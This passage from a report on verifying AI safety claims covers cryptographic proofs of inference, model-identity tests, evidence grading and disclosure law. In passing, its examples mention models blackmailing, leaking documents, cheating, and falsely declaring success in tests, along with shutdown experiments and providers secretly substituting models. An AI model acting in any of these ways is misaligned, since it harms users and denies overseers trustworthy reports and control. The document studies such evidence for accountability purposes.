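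Earlier systems were far slower or worked on much smaller models. The figures for VerInf, an earlier open-source system, come from *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's technical report. The figures for DeepProve come from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Model | Tokens proved per minute | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
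| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | About 1 | 17.7 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 6,600 | 17 seconds per request |

The methods ran on different hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of how much they have improved. VerInf, for example, ran on a small desktop machine. FlashProve's speed also counts every token in a request, including the prompt. As 孙 explains, each proof in the main test verified only the first token of the answer. Verifying every answer token took no measurable extra time, but counting only those tokens lowers the speed to about 39 per second, or 2,300 per minute.

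Creating a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Few companies would use that much GPU time on every customer's request, but a safety test involves far fewer requests. If each prompt and reply in the refusal test fitted within FlashProve's limit, proving all 500 answers from Maverick would take one H100 about 80 minutes, and checking them would take under two and a half hours.

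*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which is enough for a short refusal test but not for most agent transcripts. The Maverick test also used a compressed version of the model, converted to whole-number arithmetic. A provider that serves the model with ordinary decimal arithmetic might get slightly different answers, which the proof would not cover.

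noze reports that in August 2026 the company Attestable announced a proof system with a window of 16,000 tokens. Outsiders can't rerun Attestable's benchmarks, however, whereas Anthropic released FlashProve's code.

### What a proof leaves open

FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, which many developers treat as a trade secret. The provider also has to see the prompt to run the model, so a proof does not keep an evaluator's test private. Bucknall and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier proposals based on this kind of proof.

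Proofs arrive after the answers, so a user may act on a tampered answer before discovering the problem. The software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team verified the protocol's security in Lean, a proof-checking language, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the technical report, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that evaluators could use proofs to confirm that they are testing the model a company serves. METR, for instance, could compare the commitment for the snapshot it tested with the one for the released Claude Mythos 5.2. Matching commitments would show that the two are the same model, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a new commitment and might barely affect the model's behavior.

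Anthropic also suggests that a provider could prove that a search found nothing, for example that a model used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of code and found none. The proof would establish that the search took place, but a model with poor instructions or the wrong tools could miss an obvious flaw even after a million tokens.

### Cheaper checks and tests of model identity

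A provider can avoid most of the work of proving a calculation by proving only random parts of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the steps with a Merkle tree and then reveals a random selection. On models including Llama 2 7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. If 1% of the possible checks would expose a fault, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of finding it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes other checks that need less computation but also give weaker guarantees. One uses a fingerprint of the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens.

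Unlike these methods, statistical tests can be run without the provider's help, using only the answers its interface returns. Suppose a model asked to name a colour replies "blue" 70% of the time. If an interface advertised as serving this model replies "blue" in only 50 of 100 attempts, chance is a very unlikely explanation, though it would be a reasonable one for 64. A real test combines many prompts and compares whole answers.

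In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin applied such a test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models. They found that 11 gave a detectably different pattern of answers from the weights Meta had released. Compressing a model to save money or adding a hidden instruction can also change its answers, so the result doesn't prove that those 11 were cheating.

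The tester needs comparison answers that are known to come from the real model. Anyone can generate these for an open-weight model. For a closed model, an evaluator could save answers from the checkpoint it tested before release and compare them with the product's answers. A match would rule out a crude substitution, but the comparison could miss a model that differs only on requests about weapons. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

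### A proven score from a flawed test

Suppose the developer in the refusal example committed to the prompts and grading program in advance, ran the test in an enclave, and proved that the answers came from the same weights its customers use. If the hardware and software were sound, readers could then rule out edited files, a substituted model and leaked prompts.

The grader would again count 25 harmful answers as refusals, so the score would still be 94% when the model's real refusal rate is 89%. The mistake would also be harder to find because the enclave hides the replies. To avoid this, the developer and evaluator could agree beforehand to have the program release 59 randomly chosen replies. There is about a 95% chance that at least one of them would expose the grader's mistake.

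## Grading a complete release and choosing what to publish

The 59 random replies and the proof would serve different purposes, as the artifacts in most releases do. To judge a release, a reader can list its claims, find the artifacts relevant to each, and then look for reasons to trust the evidence less.

### Which artifacts bear on which claims

The grid below assumes that a developer ran one ordinary test, or ran it on both models if the claim compares two. Each cell grades one artifact on its own. "Can support" means a favourable finding makes the claim more likely to be true. "Can only refute" means the artifact can contradict the claim or expose a fault in the evidence for it, but can't support it. Absence and bounds have separate rows because a test can support a limit such as "under 1%" but not "never".

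| Claim | Scores | Transcripts | Prompts and grading rules | Code | Weights | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Can support | Can support | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can support | Can support |
| Rate on the developer's prompts | Can support | Can support | Can only refute | Can only refute | No bearing | Can support |
| Comparison | Can support | Can support | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can support | Can support |
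| Absence ("never") | Can only refute | Can only refute | No bearing | No bearing | Can only refute | Can only refute |
| Bound ("under 1%") | Can support | Can support | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can support | Can support |
| Cause | No bearing | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can support | Can support |
| Adequacy of a product's filter | Can only refute | Can support | Can only refute | Can only refute | No bearing | Can support |
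| Fitness for release | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can only refute | Can support |

Prompts, grading rules and code contain no results, so they can't support a claim by themselves, but they can undermine one. If a developer reports that a model deleted a user's files without permission, the full prompt may show that the user had given permission. The code may show that other software took the action, as when Bronder's translating model declared success on behalf of a player that hadn't declared it. Neither the prompt nor the code has any bearing on a claim that a model never does something, because only a run can provide a counterexample.

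A score supports an existence claim only if the grader's false alarms can't explain it, as with Grok 4.7's high cheating rate.

Scores from an experiment, such as Google DeepMind's shutdown tests with different instructions, can support a causal claim. A single score can't, because it doesn't show what would have happened under other conditions.

Outsiders can use released weights to test a model's refusal training, but not a product's filter, which isn't part of the weights. Only an outside reviewer can support the claim that a model is fit to release, because a reviewer may see all the evidence along with the developer's standard for acceptable risk. Whether that standard is strict enough is still a value judgement.

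### Why the artifacts don't form a ladder

Weights allow the most checks, but readers can't use them to confirm a reported score without the prompts. A plain list of the developer's verdicts on each prompt would be better evidence about that score.

One authentic transcript can also be better evidence for an existence claim than the weights. If the behaviour occurs once in a million runs, someone who runs the model 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

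Artifacts can also jointly support a claim that none of them supports alone. For example, a researcher who has the prompts, code and weights can rerun the test and confirm the reported rate.

### Reasons to lower a rating

How strongly an artifact supports a claim depends on the quality of the test. GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty apply to AI tests with little change. AI tests need a sixth reason because GRADE is based on the assumption that a study happened as described.

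| Reason | What it means in an AI test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The grader makes mistakes, or the developer drops some runs | A word search misses blackmail threats that avoid two words |
| Inconsistency | Reruns disagree and nobody can explain why | Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 57% of Anthropic's runs and in all ten of Inspect Evals' runs |
| Indirectness | The checkpoint, safeguards or users differ from those in the claim, or the model suspects a test | Meta's ranking came from a version of Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download |
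| Imprecision | The confidence interval includes the threshold | A 94% refusal rate on 100 prompts, with a 90% threshold |
| Publication bias | The developer may have left out other tests or reviews | A company publishes the best of several checkpoints |
| No outside check | Nobody independent has seen the evidence | The system card's 84% blackmail rate for Opus 4 |

A test designed for the claim, with rules fixed in advance, could start with a rating of "high", and incidental evidence, such as a few weeks of public use without a reported incident, could start at "low". Readers would then lower the rating as GRADE reviewers do, counting each problem once. For example, evaluation awareness belongs under indirectness, so it shouldn't lower the rating again as a bias.

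Readers could also raise a rating, as GRADE allows, when skilled testers remove a model's refusals and the model still can't help with a weapon. The test favours an attacker more than the product does, so the result is stronger evidence that the product can't help either.

### The three tiers of Vishwarupe and colleagues

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to link the strength of a safety claim to who can see its evidence. In the public tier, authors release prompts, code, grading rules and version identifiers, with instructions clear enough for others to rerun the work. The claim then has full empirical support.

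If publishing the evidence would create a material risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine it instead. The authors publish a summary and justify their redactions, and the claim counts as strong but qualified. If even confidential review isn't feasible, the authors can mention the claim as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

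The made-up submission about weapons has one claim in each of the three tiers. The panel reviews the first claim, that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. The second, that refusals rose from 71% to 94% on a public test, needs no confidential review. The third, that incidents didn't escalate during 90 days of monitoring, counts only as context.

The panel finds the threshold claim adequately supported within its scope, with three caveats. The testers used no agent scaffold and didn't check for evaluation awareness, and their grader disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. The authors left that 8% out of their threshold calculation. At that rate, the grader would be wrong on about 190 of the 2,400 prompts, which could change the verdict if the score was close to the threshold.

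Under both the tiers and the grid, hidden evidence should weaken a safety claim. But the tiers describe how well outsiders can check a test, not which claims the test can support. Even a fully public refusal test can't show that a model never gives a harmful answer, or that a filter would stop a persistent attacker.

The tiers also don't account for a developer's motives. Even before the police confirmed it, Anthropic's admission about the false murder tip deserved more trust than a flattering claim based on equally private logs would have.

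### Navaie's ladder and rubric

Navaie proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels:

- full public release
- public release with sensitive parts redacted
- access for vetted outsiders
- delayed release, with the reason published immediately

A committee with at least one outside expert decides what to withhold. Its members sign a public log entry that lists the kinds of material withheld and a date for reconsidering the decision. If someone appeals, a second committee reviews it, and at least half of that committee's members must be new.

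Unlike the tiers, the ladder doesn't automatically weaken a claim when fewer people can see the evidence. Navaie's scoring rubric can give full marks for transparency to a paper that withholds material if the paper lists what is missing, justifies withholding it, explains how outsiders can get access, and sets a condition for reconsidering the decision.

The rubric compensates by marking independent verification separately, as one of eight principles that are each scored 0, 1 or 2. The others include full reporting, red-teaming and a structured account of uncertainty. Full marks for verification require a replication by another team, a structured attack by outsiders, or a release package that outsiders have used to test the claim. Navaie expects researchers to follow all eight principles when a claim is used to justify deployment, with documented exceptions for dangerous information.

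Navaie tried the rubric on eight influential alignment papers and reports an agreement between coders of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But a second coder scored only three of the papers, for a total of 24 marks. The two coders, both on the author team, agreed exactly on 20 of those marks (83%, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 93%). This shows that a second person can apply the rubric, but not that people outside the team would agree on the marks.

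Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. The group averages are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1 out of 2, so only one group scored near zero. Readers can spot the mismatch because Navaie released the averages.

Navaie suggests choosing some important claims by lottery for independent verification, to discourage empty compliance. At a hypothetical rate of one claim in ten, a company that made 20 such claims would have an 88% chance of having at least one checked.

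### Misuse, deterrence and capture

Publishing a working weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that only their public tier requires publication, and that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine material they can't release. This is a good answer for most tests, but when a test is too dangerous even for a confidential panel, a developer with excellent evidence gets no credit for it. That is probably acceptable, since readers can't tell that developer from one with poor evidence.

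Stricter rules might also drive companies away from peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy that peer review brings, and that a claim a company can't show even to a confidential reviewer deserves less trust anyway. This answer works less well for system cards, because companies publish those themselves and a conference rule wouldn't cover them.

Navaie accepts that if only one company invites hostile replication, it takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. Navaie therefore proposes that conferences, funders and regulators impose similar duties on everyone. Funders would also set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

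Reviewer capture is harder to prevent because few people are qualified to assess these tests, and some of them have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit panel members to three-year terms, log their access to the evidence, and exclude anyone who has co-written a paper with the authors in the previous five years.

The paper is less consistent about who could serve on the panel. The main text allows only unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, but an appendix also admits evaluators such as METR, provided that no single developer supplies most of their funding. The stricter rule would exclude much of the available expertise, and the looser one would raise the same questions about social ties that Gyges asked about METR. The trial would be small in either case, with at most five papers per conference and 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each.

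### Grading an invented release

Suppose a company releases a chatbot and makes four claims about it: that the model never gives harmful answers, that it gives them to fewer than 1% of harmful requests, that the product's filter stops skilled attackers for a week, and that the product is fit for release.

The company publishes its score of zero harmful answers to 400 prompts, along with 20 randomly chosen transcripts and the weights of the version it tested. It keeps the full prompt set and the code private. A check by hand suggests its grader catches 70% of harmful answers.

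The score alone does not establish "fewer than 1%". The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 0.75%, but allowing for the harmful answers that the grader misses raises it to 1.1%. The 20 transcripts contain no harmful answers, but a sample that small is consistent with a rate of up to 14%. The transcripts are more useful for seeing what the prompts are like.

A reader might now rate the evidence for "fewer than 1%" as low. The rating starts at high, then drops one level for imprecision and another because outsiders can't inspect the other 380 prompts or rerun the test.

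Outsiders then run the model on 3,000 new prompts and read every reply. They find six harmful answers, a rate of 0.2% with an interval from about 0.1% to 0.4%. Those six answers refute the claim that the model "never" gives harmful answers. They don't show that the company misreported its score, because a model with a 0.2% rate would give no harmful answers on 400 prompts about 45% of the time. They don't confirm the score either, because the prompts were different.

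The claim of "fewer than 1%" now has much better support, and a reader could reasonably raise its rating to moderate. The rating falls short of high because real users will write other kinds of requests and may try more than once.

Nothing in the release supports the claim about the filter. The weights don't include the filter, and the company didn't run tests with skilled attackers or over a week of attempts. The claim that the model is fit for release is therefore unsupported too, especially as the company hasn't stated how much risk it would accept. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that without its filter the model probably gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests like those tested.

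### The smallest release for each claim

A developer can work backwards from the claim it wants outsiders to believe. Every release in the table also needs a scope statement.

| Claim | Smallest useful release |
|---|---|
| Existence | One full transcript, including the instructions the model received |
| Rate | The verdict on each prompt, the grading rule, the grader's error rates, and random transcripts chosen by an outsider |
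| Comparison | The same material for both models, with identical prompts and settings |
| Absence | None, so the developer should claim a bound instead |
| Bound | Everything a rate needs, plus the prompts and an account of elicitation, which a reviewer can see in confidence |
| Cause | Results with and without the supposed cause, and a full account of what else changed |
| Adequacy of a safeguard | The attackers' skills and hours, their best attempts (in confidence if necessary), and access to the product for new attacks |
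| Fitness for release | The standard set before testing, the evidence for each supporting claim, and an outside review of the whole argument |

Much of this is easy and safe to publish. Verdicts, run counts and grader error rates give almost no help to someone planning an attack. Russinovich's release policy is an example of how a developer can share verdicts without the answers they are based on.

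Developers also need to name the exact test. Reuel and colleagues give the example of "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", where the score is the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of MATH. They found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation their system checks for.

Causal claims can require a lot of material. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a claim that training on human feedback reduces toxic outputs by 80%. They would ask for the training settings, the reward model, the evaluation software and the checkpoint from before that training. Without the settings and the earlier checkpoint, readers could confirm that the new model was less toxic but would struggle to tell whether the training was the reason.

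### What the law requires, and who sees it

Current laws and agreements ask for less than the table above, and much of what they require never reaches the public.

| Source of the duty | What companies show | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk reports, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A risk framework, with summaries and results of risk assessments | The public |
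| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A risk framework | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Company disclosures and safety incidents | The state |
| White House accord | Reports from internal teams and auditors | A committee of the company's board |

In the EU, companies can comply with the AI Act without signing the Code. But from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can demand information, access to models or a recall. A regulator with access to a model can run new tests, which is more useful than having five transcripts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as ongoing throughout a model's life, so a single set of tests at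 launch isn't enough.

California requires more public disclosure. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how third parties were involved. The law firm ZwillGen puts the cutoff for "large" at $500 million in annual revenue. It also notes that a system card can satisfy the duty and that companies may make necessary redactions. A company can therefore comply without releasing any prompts or transcripts.

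An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators dropped that requirement before the bill became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national standard, but METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer shows that its argument is sound.

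New York's law largely follows California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the main additions as incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and regulatory oversight. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules could eventually require more detailed evidence.

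The White House accord is the only one of the four that calls for an outside auditor at every company it covers, but it is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. The auditor assesses whether a company's safety controls work, and an independent committee of its board receives the findings (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

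In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines don't cover the release of the findings either.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls it helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can read the two-page accord and confirm that the definitions are missing.

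A company could therefore meet the December deadline by commissioning a narrow audit that the public never sees. If it later cites that audit as evidence that a model is safe, it should publish the auditor's conclusions along with an audit card, and state what it redacted.
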